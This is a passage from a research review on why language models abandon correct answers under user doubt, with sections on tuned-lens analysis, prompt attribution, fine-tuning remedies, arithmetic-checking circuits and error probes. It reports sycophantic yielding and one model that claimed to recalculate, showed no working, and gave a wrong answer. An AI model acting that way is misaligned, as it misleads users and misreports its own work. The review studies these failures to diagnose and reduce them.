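2. Multiply it by the matrix $A_\ell$ and add the list of numbers $b_\ell$. These are the trained parts, and they translate the hidden state into the form that the last layer uses.
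3. Rescale the result with LayerNorm, as the model itself does before producing output.
4. Multiply by $W_U$, the model's own output matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Zhang and colleagues then plotted the probability of the right answer's token minus that of the wrong answer's token at each layer. If the right answer is "yes" and layer 20 decodes to 70% "yes" and 20% "no", the value at that layer is 0.5. A negative value means the wrong answer is more probable at that layer. They ran this on three Llama models because OpenAI does not release the hidden states of its models.

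In a typical failure, the curve for the first answer rose through the later layers and ended well above zero. After "Are you sure?", the curve for the same question fluctuated around zero and ended below it. The internal answer's average switching frequency was 14.1% during the recheck, compared with 8.3% during the first answer. If these are shares of the steps between layers, a 32-layer model would switch about 4.4 times before its second answer and 2.6 times before its first.

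Zhang and colleagues also compared "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong." They measured how much the model's internal answers differed using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.10 is roughly the gap between a 90% and a 50% chance of "yes", and 0.02 is roughly the gap between 90% and 75%. They averaged the divergence over all the questions and over the layers from 15 up, excluding earlier layers because those did not decode into anything meaningful. In Llama-3-8B, the average was 0.0186 between the two follow-ups and 0.1074 between "Are you sure?" and the initial answer. They concluded that a seemingly fair question affects the model much like a flat denial.

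The overturn rates for Llama-3-8B fit this conclusion, since they were almost the same for the two prompts (58.2% and 58.4%). But both follow-ups come after the question and the model's first answer, and both end with "Think and answer again". None of that text is present when the model first answers. The internal answers may therefore be similar because the conversations are similar, regardless of the doubt they express. A neutral follow-up, such as asking the model to state its answer again, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The two prompts also had different effects on other models. GPT-4o overturned 11.3% of its correct answers after "Are you sure?" and only 5.3% after "You are wrong", while o1-preview overturned 13.2% and 24.3%.

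As with probes, later layers may not use the answer that the tuned lens reads. The wavering could cause the wrong answer, or it might only reflect that the model is undecided, with small fluctuations around 50% counted as switches. Researchers could test this by patching hidden states from the first answer into the recheck and seeing whether the original answer returns.

Singha Roy, Jhaveri and Triantafyllopoulos (2025), in *Interpreting and Mitigating Unwanted Uncertainty in LLMs*, intervened on attention heads. They hid a fact in a long text, had Llama-3.1-8B answer a question about it correctly, and asked whether it was sure, yes or no. The model confirmed its correct answer 67.5% of the time. They then looked for heads that attended strongly to the word "yes" or "no" when the model failed to confirm a correct answer, and disabled the highest-scoring ones. Disabling five heads raised the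 confirmation rate to 82.5%, but disabling 20 lowered it to 54.0%, so disabling only a small set of heads helped.

Switching off these heads might have just made the model say "yes" more often. To check, Singha Roy and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the conversation, and the model still rejected all of them. This is a useful control, but the model also rejected them all before the heads were switched off, so the wrong answers may have been too easy to spot. The 400 test conversations also used only five different hidden facts. The experiment is good evidence that particular heads contribute to backing down in this setting, but weaker evidence that switching them off leaves the model's ability to judge answers intact. Singha Roy and colleagues also found trade-offs when they applied the method to other tasks.

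### Which part of the prompt drives the change

The tuned lens needs access to hidden states, so Zhang and colleagues developed another method that works on OpenAI's models too. They call it PACT, for Prompt Attribution and Contribution Tracking. It removes part of the prompt and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes:

$$\text{PACT}(x_i, y) = \text{LP}(x \setminus \{x_i\}, y) - \text{LP}(x, y)$$

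Here $x$ is the whole prompt, $x_i$ is the token or passage to remove, $y$ is the model's answer, and LP is the log-probability of that answer. They replaced the removed text with a blank space. For answers longer than one token they averaged the tokens' log-probabilities, but OpenAI's interface let them score only one-token answers, so they used PACT on yes/no questions.

As printed, the formula gives a negative score to text that supported the answer. Suppose the model switches to "no" with a probability of 0.8, and the probability falls to 0.3 without the words "Are you sure?" The log-probabilities are −0.22 and −1.20, so the score is −1.20 − (−0.22) = −0.98. Zhang and colleagues describe supporting text as a positive contribution in their colour charts, so they presumably reversed the sign when they drew them.

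In one case where GPT-4o overturned a correct answer, every token of the recheck request supported the new answer, but only 4 of the 10 question tokens did. In a case where it kept its answer, 10 of the 11 question tokens supported that answer, but only 4 of the 9 request tokens did. Zhang and colleagues then removed whole passages (the question, the first answer or the request) and counted how often each contributed most. When a model overturned a correct answer, the largest contribution came most often from the request. They call this prompt bias, meaning that the request influences the new answer more than the original question does. They relate it to an earlier finding that models favour answers suggested by the end of the prompt.

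Part of this result follows from how the cases were chosen. In every overturned case, the model answered correctly before the request and incorrectly after it. Removing the request mostly restores the earlier situation, so it should make the wrong answer less likely whatever caused the switch. The smaller effect of removing the question is more informative. If a model had reconsidered the question, its new answer should depend on what the question was, but these models often switched to the other answer almost regardless of the question.

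Deleting text also creates prompts that a model would rarely meet. With the question blanked out, the conversation is just "yes" followed by "Are you sure?", and the model's response may reveal little about how it handles a normal conversation. Removing one token at a time can also hide the influence of redundant text. If "Are you sure?" and "answer again" each suggest that something is wrong, deleting either one may change nothing, so both will look unimportant. When models kept a right answer, the first answer was never the largest contributor, even though it was identical to the second. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean that models don't rely on their earlier success, but redundancy could also explain it. A model that can still see the question can produce the same answer again, so deleting the first answer would have little effect even if the model normally used it.

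### Two remedies

If the request to recheck draws the model away from the question, repeating the question after the request should help. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the prompt "Are you sure? Think and answer again. Is human a kind of animals?"

They also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. They took conversations in which the model had overturned a right answer, changed the second answer back to the right one, and trained the model on the corrected conversations. They used four examples for Llama-3.1-8B and ten for each GPT model, the minimum OpenAI accepts. The training took three minutes and cost less than a cent. The repair rates below, except those for the plain recheck, are calculated from the accuracy figures.

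| Model | Condition | Overturn rate | Repair rate | Accuracy after recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain recheck | 11.3% | 29% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | Question repeated | 6.0% | 29% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 0% | 25% | 87.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain recheck | 34.0% | 52% | 62.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Question repeated | 23.1% | 40% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Fine-tuned | 0% | 6% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain recheck | 58.8% | 68% | 49.2% |
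| Llama-3.1-8B | Question repeated | 52.8% | 64% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | 0% | 2% | 70.3% |

Repeating the question worked best on GPT-4o, where it nearly halved the overturn rate without reducing repairs. This is evidence for prompt bias, because the repeated text added no new information. But accuracy after the recheck was still slightly lower than for the first answers, and the benefit depended on how the request was worded. When the user proposed the other answer, repeating the question raised GPT-3.5's overturn rate from 26.4% to 36.7%.

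After fine-tuning, Llama no longer overturned its right answers, but it had almost stopped changing its wrong ones too. Its repair rate fell from 68% to about 2%, and the second pass raised accuracy by just 0.7 points. GPT-3.5 behaved similarly. After fine-tuning, it kept all its right answers when the user said "You are wrong", but it repaired only about 3% of its wrong ones, compared with 34% before.

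This isn't surprising, because in every training example the first answer was right and the second repeated it. A model could fit these examples perfectly by always repeating its first answer. The reverse happened in an experiment by Yang and colleagues, where a model trained only on wrong first answers learned to swap yes and no.

GPT-4o is the exception. It was given the same kind of examples but still corrected about a quarter of its wrong answers, and its accuracy rose by 4.1 points. In another test with ten examples, it overturned only 0.5% of its right answers. Perhaps GPT-4o already had usable information about which answers were wrong, and the training only removed the pressure to change the others. But this result comes from one model on one dataset, and a second test on different questions would be needed before concluding that GPT-4o can distinguish its right answers from its wrong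 ones.

### Doubt, disagreement and room to recalculate

Backing down when a user objects is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Research on sycophancy has tested newer models and harder questions than the BoolQ experiment did. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning problems and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!"

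| Model | Right at first (of 200) | "Are you sure?": overturned / repaired | "You are wrong!": overturned / repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 / 7 | 14 / 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 / 6 | 30 / 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 / 10 | 93 / 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 / 12 | 14 / 18 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when the user expressed doubt, but fewer than a quarter when the user contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving up 7% of its right answers after doubt and 71% after a contradiction. So not all language models respond to "Are you sure?" as if it meant "You are wrong." The response to each phrase seems to depend on how the developer trained the model. Gemini 3 Pro gained five right answers after being asked "Are you sure?", which shows that simply asking for a recheck can help even a model with high initial accuracy.

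Saadat and Nemzer had no condition in which the model answered again without any objection, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) added that control by replaying each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once with only that line deleted, and comparing how often the model switched its answer. In about 760,000 replays with eleven recent models, the models most swayed by an opposing opinion were not generally the ones most swayed by a user merely disputing the answer. On moral questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion made GPT-5 mini switch 38.1 points more often, while a mild dispute added only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7. Across ten of the models, the correlation between rankings by the effect of opinions and by the effect of disputes was about zero.

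Huang and Zhang asked each moral question in two opposite ways, whether the action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, so a consistent model should answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. Under pressure, models shifted towards "no" whichever way the question was asked in 37 of 90 combinations of model and wording, and towards "yes" in only 9. Zhang and colleagues asked each BoolQ question in one form only, so some of their overturned answers may reflect a preference for the word "no" after an objection. Separate overturn rates for questions whose right answer is "yes" and those whose right answer is "no" would show how many.

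The same objection can also lead one model to recalculate and another to switch its answer without showing any working. Huang and Zhang gave six models a problem that requires following a small program through many rounds, and asked whether a number ended above or below a threshold. When a user objected politely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did the calculation again. The share of its replies with visible working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% for four of the six polite objections, and about nine in ten of those replies gave the correct answer. As a result, it was far more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. The pattern was reversed for Claude Haiku 4.5. When a user stated the opposite view and Haiku replied without visible working, it switched its answer 98% of the time. In one case, it had traced 54 rounds correctly, but when the user objected, it said it was recalculating,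 showed no working, and gave a new, wrong value.

This suggests another reason why the Llama models did so badly on BoolQ. The prompt told them to think carefully but allowed only a one-word reply, so they could not write out any reasoning. A simple factual question may not need much reasoning anyway. *Who Flips?* (2026), which tested whether models keep correct answers against plausible but wrong arguments, reports more switching on moral disputes, security studies and law than on mathematics.

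When a user objects to a model's answer, the model may treat the objection as evidence about the answer and give it too much weight. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false claim shifted the answers by about the same amount in both cases, so the common explanation, that training on human ratings teaches a model to please the user, accounts for at most part of sycophancy. False claims from sources that seemed reliable, such as an expert or a textbook, had more influence than the user's own.

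### Telling good revisions from bad ones

An ideal fix would block harmful revisions and allow helpful ones. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) explains why this is difficult. A revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right and helpful only when that answer was wrong, so any signal that separates harmful revisions from helpful ones must also separate right first answers from wrong ones. Unless a filter brings in new information, it can be no better than the model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

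The argument is true by definition, so its usefulness depends on how well a model can tell whether its first answer was right. Hu measured this in six model families by telling each model that several peers disagreed with its answer, without giving any reasons. The best available signals, including the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities, predicted whether the first answer was right with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89. That is well above chance, but a filter built on these signals would still make many mistakes. Probes on the hidden states scored 0.81 to 0.83, within the same range. A classifier that read the model's written reasons for revising scored 0.46, slightly below chance.

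Hu then steered the models along the direction in their hidden states that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If the models used that direction to decide which answers to revise, steering should have reduced harmful revisions more than helpful ones. At moderate steering strengths, the two rates moved together, to within 3 percentage points, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The direction carried information about correctness, but steering along it mainly changed how often the models revised.

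The one exception, which Hu regards as unusable, was Qwen2.5-3B at the highest strength. Its rate of harmful revisions fell from 96% to about 34%, while its rate of helpful ones fell from 98% to about 68%. The model lost many good revisions but became more selective. By the accuracy formula, revising improves accuracy only if the model's first accuracy is below about 51% at the original rates, or about 67% at the new ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such effect, so this may be a peculiarity of one small model, but it does show that the two kinds of revision can be at least partly separated.

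Other interventions suggest that yielding to a user and accepting correct information depend on some of the same weights (the numbers fixed in training). Shapira and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for the individual weights that most supported yielding to a user's doubt or wrong suggestion. Setting just 1,000 of these weights to zero, out of billions, greatly reduced yielding and left general abilities nearly unchanged. But the models also became less likely to accept *correct* information from reliable sources. When Shapira and colleagues repeated the search using only cases in which a model followed a reliable source, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. By comparison, two searches for yielding alone, using different examples, shared 70% to 85% of their weights. The overlap between the two behaviours is substantial but incomplete, which leaves some hope of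 separating them.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a different method in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They compared how models respond when a user objects to a correct answer without evidence and when a user supplies a relevant note after a wrong answer. In four open models, the neurons and attention heads that mattered most for the two responses overlapped heavily. On one set of questions, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same. The steering directions for the two responses were also similar, with a cosine of about 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

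Ma and colleagues trained models to keep right answers under pressure, much as Zhang and colleagues had, but also tested whether the models still accepted evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unjustified yielding fell by 32.9 points, but its rate of justified correction fell by about 50 points. When the training included examples where the model should change its answer as well as examples where it should keep it, both behaviours improved on three of the four datasets for Llama-3.1-8B, but on only one of the four for Qwen3-8B. So a model can partly learn to tell these cases apart if its training includes both. An attempt to make the two steering directions independent also gave modest gains, raising the number of settings that improved selectivity from 5 to 10 out of 36.

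Prompts alone seem to offer less. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, showed 23 open models the unanimous answers of four other models, which were sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They had the models answer immediately and tested five prompts meant to stop them from giving in. Each prompt that helped models keep right answers also made them reject more good corrections. On MMLU, the strongest published prompt preserved 7.9 points of right answers but lost 15.3 points of good corrections.

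Letting the models work through the question before answering did help on MMLU subjects where they could reliably derive the answer. It raised the share of right answers they kept by 7.2 points and the share of good corrections they accepted by 9.6 points. This fits Hu's argument, because a fresh derivation is new information about whether the first answer was right. On GPQA's hard science questions and on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, Hussain and Nielbo found that models that reasoned first again kept more right answers only by accepting fewer corrections.

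## How models check arithmetic without redoing it

A model can revise selectively only if it can judge its first answers. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced how four small models make that judgement for one of the easiest answers to check, the sum of two single-digit numbers. All four models could do the sums perfectly, but they tended to accept a wrong sum if the solution stated the same wrong number twice.

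### The task

Each prompt contains a word problem, a worked solution and an unfinished sentence judging the solution. In one example, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. The solution contains the equation 5 + 8 = 13 and the final answer that Jane has 13 apples. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model must supply the next word, such as "valid" or "invalid", without first writing out any working.

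Bertolazzi and colleagues put a wrong number either in the sum (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13) or in the final answer (5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16). In a third version, the same wrong number appears in both places: "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." They pair every prompt that contains an error with a matching prompt that doesn't, and count a pair as correct only if the model judges both prompts correctly. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that called everything valid would score zero.

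| Model | Wrong sum only | Wrong final answer only | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Three of the four models did worse than chance on the repeated error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B strongly tended to call these solutions valid. The version of Qwen trained for mathematics was almost perfect on single errors but the worst of all on repeated ones. Yet every model gave the right sum 100% of the time when it had to complete the equation itself.

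### How to find a circuit

A circuit is a small part of a model's network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and later components read from it, so researchers can draw a connection, or edge, from every component to every later one. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 84,715 edges at each token position. Activation patching could test them, but it would need a separate run for each edge.

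Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how sensitive an output is to each part of the network. For an edge that carries the activation $z$, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}$$

Here $P$ is the difference between the logits of the two verdicts. The first factor is how much the activation differs between the two prompts, and the second is how steeply $P$ changes with that activation in the corrupted run. If an activation is 3 in one run and 1 in the other, and the slope is 0.2, the estimated effect of patching is 0.4. The "clean" prompt is the one that contains the arithmetic error, because the behaviour under study is catching that error. The method assumes that $P$ changes linearly with the activation,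 so an edge can look unimportant if the slope is close to zero at the point of measurement, even though a full patch would change the verdict.

Bertolazzi and colleagues ranked the edges by the size of this estimate, using 5,000 pairs of prompts for each of eight templates. They started with the top 100 or so and added 20 at a time until the circuit's faithfulness was between 99% and 101% on another 1,000 pairs. Faithfulness is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. If the logit for "invalid" exceeds the logit for "valid" by 4 in the full model and by 3.96 in the circuit, the circuit is 99% faithful.

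Circuits of 100 to 900 edges, less than 0.1% of the total, were enough. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, keeping only the edges that recurred across templates left 245 for detecting a wrong sum and 53 for detecting a wrong final answer. Forty-nine edges were in both sets. These alone had a faithfulness of about 79% on one type of error and 83% on the other, so the model seems to use largely the same mechanism for both. Most of the 53 edges were in the middle layers, at the position of the final answer.

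### What consistency heads compare

Several of these edges lead to attention heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads. A consistency head checks whether two numbers in a text match, without recomputing either. One of them is in layer 12 of Qwen's 28 layers. Qwen splits 16 into two tokens, "1" and "6", and this head compares the digits of the final answer with those of the stated sum:

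- In "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", attention is high between the two first digits, which are both 1, and low between the second digits, 6 and 3. The mismatch is evidence of an error.
- In the correct solution, with 13 in both places, attention is high for both digits.
- In "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", attention is also high for both digits, so the wrong solution produces the same pattern as the right one.

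This comparison doesn't use the 5 or the 8. The models also have heads that do the opposite and attend strongly when the numbers differ, but these heads don't detect a repeated error either, because the numbers still match.

To test whether these heads control the verdict, Bertolazzi and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on repeated errors and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from prompts where only the sum was wrong. The model became much better at catching the repeated error. They also replaced the patterns of six randomly chosen heads for comparison, and concluded that a few consistency heads can control the verdict. Replacing the patterns of two to six heads had a similar effect in the other three models.

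The researchers also multiplied the copied patterns by about 3. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, so the patched heads had about three times their natural influence. The result shows that these heads can change the verdict when amplified, but not how much they contribute at normal strength. Part of the effect might also come from intervening in layers 12 and 13, which contained all six consistency heads but none of the random control heads.

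### Why the right sum comes too late

The model can work out that 5 + 8 is 13, but Bertolazzi and colleagues argue that it computes the sum too late to compare it with the stated 16. They trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the hidden states at each layer, using prompts with repeated errors. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers, well after the consistency heads. The circuits that compute the sum were also mostly in higher layers.

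The order of the layers matters because a transformer head in layer 12 can read only what the first 11 layers have produced, at its own position or an earlier one. If layer 22 computes the sum at the equals sign, no head in layer 12 can use it, even many words later.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this by taking Qwen's layer 22 hidden state at the first digit of the stated sum and adding it to the layer 1 hidden state at the second digit. The first digit is always 1 in these problems, because the correct sums run from 10 to 18 and the planted errors from 10 to 19. So if the correct sum is 13 and the stated sum is 16, the late layers have probably computed at the "1" that the next digit should be 3. Adding their hidden state to layer 1 makes that 3 available at the written 6, early enough for the middle layers to use.

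Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, to roughly 93%, and accuracy on prompts where only the sum was wrong did not fall much. This is the best evidence for the explanation, because supplying the missing information early nearly removed the failure. The mathematical Qwen also improved greatly with the same two layers, as did Phi-3 with layer 24 instead of layer 22. Llama improved only modestly, which Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute to the method's simplicity.

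The timing doesn't explain every difference between the models. Phi-3 fits the explanation, since its middle layers already contained readable information about the sum and it was the best at catching repeated errors. But probes also had moderate success in the middle layers of the mathematical Qwen, which was the worst. A proper check may require the sum to be available early, but that isn't enough if the heads that determine the verdict don't use it.

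### Can a circuit for successes explain failures?

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for circuits using only pairs that the models judged correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with circuits chosen this way. In one test, GPT-2 small, an early model, had to choose between two names in a sentence, such as who received a bone. Four published or automatically extracted circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right choices, but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. One circuit scored about 96% for faithfulness by the usual average but reproduced only 15% of the errors.

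A circuit can account for a model's right choices but omit components that cause its errors. In this case, adding outputs from attention heads at 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while the share of right choices it reproduced fell by 0.4 points.

This weakens any argument based on the arithmetic circuits alone. But the argument about repeated errors has further support because Bertolazzi and colleagues also intervened directly on prompts that the models got wrong. A single systematic cause is also more plausible for the arithmetic failures than for GPT-2's, since three of the arithmetic models failed on more than 85% of pairs with a repeated error, while GPT-2 chose the wrong name in fewer than 1% of cases. Even so, components outside the circuit may contribute, and edge attribution patching could have missed them.

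### The model's own wrong sums

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied errors that the model makes itself, unlike the planted errors in the experiments above. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, about 320,000 additions of three-digit numbers. It got about 1% wrong, and the hundreds digit was almost always wrong in those answers. They trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer.

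In the last layers, one probe could decode the digit the model was about to write, and another could decode the correct digit, both with over 90% accuracy. When the two disagreed, the model was probably about to make a mistake. Error detectors based on this comparison, and others trained directly on right and wrong answers, mostly exceeded 90% accuracy on a test set in which half the answers were wrong.

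A probe might do the addition itself instead of reading the model's result. To check, Sun and colleagues trained probes to read the digits of the two numbers being added from layer 5. These probes were 88% to 100% accurate. If the probes were doing the addition, they should also have been able to predict the total from layer 5, but they could do so only from much later layers. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the late layers hold partial and noisy information about the right result, which the probe refines. The timing matches what Bertolazzi and colleagues found, and some of the probes were more flexible than theirs.

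Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms in ordinary use, where errors are rare. Suppose a detector is 95% accurate on both right and wrong sums, and the model makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 sums. The detector would catch 95 of the mistakes but also flag 495 right answers, so only about one flag in six would mark an actual mistake.

Detectors trained on plain sums also worked on the steps of word problems, with about 85% accuracy when the model wrote each step as an equation and at most 72% when it wrote freely. In one test on equations, a detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones, and Sun and colleagues had the model redo each flagged step. With the best wording of the request, the model spoiled none of the 22 right steps, but it fixed only 21 of the 178 wrong ones, even though the detector's flags were fairly reliable.

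Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) got much poorer results from simple probes in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Llama 3.1 8B wrote out solutions to multi-step arithmetic problems, and the probes told right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.54, barely above chance. This may be because the probes used the average hidden state over a whole step, which could blur a signal that is strong only at the equals sign, although a probe on the step's last token did slightly worse. The problems were also more varied than plain addition.

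Zhao and colleagues got much better results with a more elaborate method. They replaced parts of the model with a substitute whose internal units are easier to interpret, then drew a graph for each step showing which units influenced which others and the output. A classifier used only summary properties of the graph, such as how many units were active and how densely they were connected. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 on arithmetic, against 0.76 for the best other method. On GSM8K it reached 0.70. The model therefore seems to compute wrong steps differently from right ones, at least in simple arithmetic. But catching 95% of the wrong arithmetic steps would also mean flagging 37% of the right ones, and the patterns that marked errors differed between types of task. Zhao and colleagues also corrected some faulty steps by changing single units, which suggests that some of these differences help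 cause the errors.

### Larger models

Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to check sums without first working them out. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked it to answer "18+5=23?" with yes or no, and then changed the 5 to a 6. They decomposed its hidden states into features, which are directions that each tend to represent something recognisable. At the "23", they found a feature for numbers separated by 5. One group of heads, the concordance heads, attended more strongly when the second number was 5, and another group, the discordance heads, attended more strongly when it was 6. There was no clear sign that the model had first calculated 23 or 24 and compared it with the stated answer.

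This supports the idea that models check and compute with separate mechanisms, but Haiku's check is better than Qwen's. It relates the stated total to one of the numbers being added, so it can reject a wrong sum even if nothing else in the text contradicts it. People use similar shortcuts, such as rejecting 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 because the answer is far too large.

The evidence for sums comes only from a couple of prompts and observed attention patterns. But Kamath and colleagues intervened on the same heads for a different question, whether a banana is yellow. Changing "yellow" towards "red" in the heads' input flipped the answer from yes to no, and amplifying or altering a single head's output could also flip it. They call their conclusion preliminary.

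### What changes when the model can write

A model can get around the timing problem by writing out its result. Once it writes "13", every layer can read the number at the following positions. Adding a late hidden state to layer 1 artificially produces a similar effect. A model that writes out its working could therefore check its arithmetic correctly using only heads that compare numbers.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, found heads of this kind. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, the model tries one combination after another, writes out each result, and marks it "not 28" or "this works". When it finds a solution, certain heads attend to the target in the question. In a test on 300 problems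 that the model had originally solved, disabling three of its 576 heads made it reject correct solutions almost every time and keep searching.

Comparing the result with the target is a good check here because the result is already written out, though it would still accept a miscalculation that happened to give the target. The mechanism also seems less concentrated in a more general model. When Lee and colleagues disabled 351 of the 1,920 attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, it usually rejected the right solution at first but then corrected itself.

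The original failure has largely disappeared in the strongest reasoning models. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) had nine of these models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, grade solutions to mathematics problems. When both the reasoning and the final answer were wrong, every model marked the solution down at least 97.4% of the time. The models often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, the step the small models skipped.

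That strategy fails when the answer is right but the reasoning is bad. Sun, Yeo and their colleagues made such solutions by deleting a necessary step, shuffling the steps, removing a fact from the question, or arguing in a circle. The models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, but o1 caught only 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT 5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%. One flawed solution used a meaningless "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to justify the number of trucks in a collection. GPT 6 Astra gave this solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain.

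In four open models, replacing the activations for a valid final answer with those for an invalid one often flipped the verdict, so the answer influenced how the models judged the reasoning. The models may have missed some flaws because they marked leniently, since a solution that skips a step can still look acceptable. Human graders did little better than chance on such solutions, even though they, like the models, had instructions and examples.

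## The internal signal that an answer is wrong

A consistency head compares two numbers, but a short factual answer doesn't contain such a pair. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, nothing else in the text contradicts it. Models still reject some of their own wrong answers to questions like this, and it isn't obvious how.

Under greedy decoding, a model writes the answer that its probabilities favour. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 0.5, Canberra 0.4 and Melbourne 0.1, so it writes "Sydney". If it has only those probabilities to go on when it reviews the answer, Sydney still looks best. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, call this a first-order system, in which the signal that selects the answer also determines the confidence in it. They argue that such a system can never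 conclude that it made a mistake. This is slightly too strong, because if the probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the model could work out that its best answer is more likely wrong than right, though it still couldn't name a better one.

Their alternative comes from research on how people and animals judge their own decisions. In a second-order system, a separate evaluation forms after the answer is complete and draws on partly different evidence, so its verdict can differ from the answer. They compare this to recall and recognition, since someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. To answer a question, a model has to retrieve a fact. Once the answer is in the text, the model can attend to both question and answer from later positions and assess whether they fit.

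The newline right after the answer is a natural place to look for this evaluation, because its hidden state can depend on the question and the answer but not on anything later, such as a request to check. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, had found that this hidden state influences the confidence a model reports. The new study tested whether the same signal also helps a model detect and correct errors.

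### Gemma checks its own trivia answers

Kumaran and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3 27B and 7,227 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. Each question had four steps, all at temperature 0:

1. Gemma gave a short answer without any reasoning.
2. It rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
3. In a new prompt, it saw the question and its answer and judged whether the answer was correct, with a single letter, Y or N.
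4. It then saw its verdict as well, and gave what it now believed to be the correct answer.

Gemma approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. These figures depend on two things: how well Gemma can tell right answers from wrong ones, and how readily it says "no". A measure called d′ ("d-prime") isolates the first:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of right answers that the model approves, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that it approves. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.98)$ is about 2.05. A model that approves right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

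Gemma's d′ was 1.67 (the rounded percentages above give about 1.6). A model with the same d′ and no bias towards either verdict would approve about 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Gemma could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but it was heavily biased towards approving them.

The verdict strongly affected whether Gemma changed a wrong answer. It changed 97% of those it had flagged and 27% of those it had approved. Only about a third of these changes produced a right answer, whether or not Gemma had flagged the error. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The gain and the reported significance test imply that Gemma repaired roughly 310 wrong answers and overturned roughly 40 right ones, a repair rate of about 17% and an overturn rate of about 0.8%. By the accuracy formula, revision at these rates would help any model that starts below about 96%.

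Kumaran and colleagues argue that the gain requires a separate evaluation, because at temperature 0 Gemma can't have found better answers by random sampling. But the last prompt, unlike the first, allowed reasoning, and the second answers often contained some. Part of the gain may come from writing out that reasoning. Asking the question afresh, with reasoning allowed and without the first answer, would show how much.

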